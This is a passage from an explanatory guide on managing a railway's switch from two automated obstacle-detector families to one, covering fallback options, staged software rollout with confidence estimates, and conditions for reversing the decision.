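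It should also list anything else the whole fleet depends on, such as a remote-assistance desk, a single map or a single data centre, and test each under the load expected in a major disruption. The San Francisco stoppages began at a remote-assistance desk.

### What to keep in reserve

A railway that consolidates needs something to use when A fails. A sensible minimum has three parts:

- The previous approved version of A, stored so that staff can load it on any train. It protects against faults introduced by an update.
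- A restricted way of running that needs no detector, such as a human driver at low speed. It protects against old faults that are in every version.
- A copy of B that checks recordings in the office, with a contract option to put it back on the trains. It keeps open the way back to two families.

The restricted mode needs enough resources. For example, the railway can't run 60 trains with drivers if it employs only ten. The stored version also lacks later improvements and may not work at all with a new camera, so the railway has to retest it whenever the hardware changes.

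### Staging updates

Putting a new release on a few trains first limits the damage from a new fault. Here is one possible plan for 100 trains. The last column uses the 3/*n* rule to give the highest fault rate still possible, at 95% confidence, if nobody has seen a fault by the end of the stage.

| Stage | Trains with the new release | Total train-days so far | A fault could still occur once in |
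| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 4 weeks | 5 | 140 | 47 train-days |
| Next 4 weeks | 25 | 840 | 280 train-days |
| Next 13 weeks, including winter | 80 | 8,120 | 2,700 train-days |

The first stage finds only common faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 train-days has a 13% chance of appearing in it. Using few trains still helps with rarer faults, because it limits how often they recur between discovery and repair. If the repair takes two weeks, the expected number of recurrences in that time is 1.4 with 100 trains and 0.07 with five.

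Each stage should include the conditions in which the update could go wrong. A release staged during the summer holidays will encounter few school buses and no snow, so the plan keeps 20 trains on the old version until the new one has run through a winter.

Installing a new fix in stages makes sense because it may contain new faults, but this leaves known faults in service for longer. Waymo took 13 days to install its school-bus fix. An approved earlier version has already been through the stages, so if the current version has a dangerous fault, the railway should reinstall the earlier one everywhere at once, as Airbus asked airlines to do.

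Staging works only if the railway knows which version each train runs. Airbus warns airlines that inspecting a computer's hardware no longer reveals its full configuration if its software can be updated on board the aircraft. The railway therefore needs an electronic record for every train, and staff should check each record against the train itself.

### What would reverse the decision

The managers should agree on the grounds for reversal before they drop B, because afterwards the savings will be visible every year and the risk mostly won't. For the example railway, these would be reasonable grounds for a new cost comparison between A alone and both families:

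- B's checks of the recordings show that it detects more than 80% of the obstacles A misses. In the earlier budget, this was the point at which a second detector became a better purchase than more testing.
- A dangerous fault turns up in both the current and the stored version of A, so there is nothing to go back to.
- A grounding or restriction lasts longer than the railway can run a reduced timetable. Waymo's 37 days without normal freeway driving would be too long for many railways.
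- The supplier changes A's base model, withdraws support for the stored version or refuses to disclose changes.

The first of these would take time to assess, because A misses only about one obstacle a year out of 1,000. The railway would need many years of its own recordings, or shared recordings from other railways, to distinguish 80% from 50%. The fourth can happen overnight, and the contract with B's supplier should allow for that.
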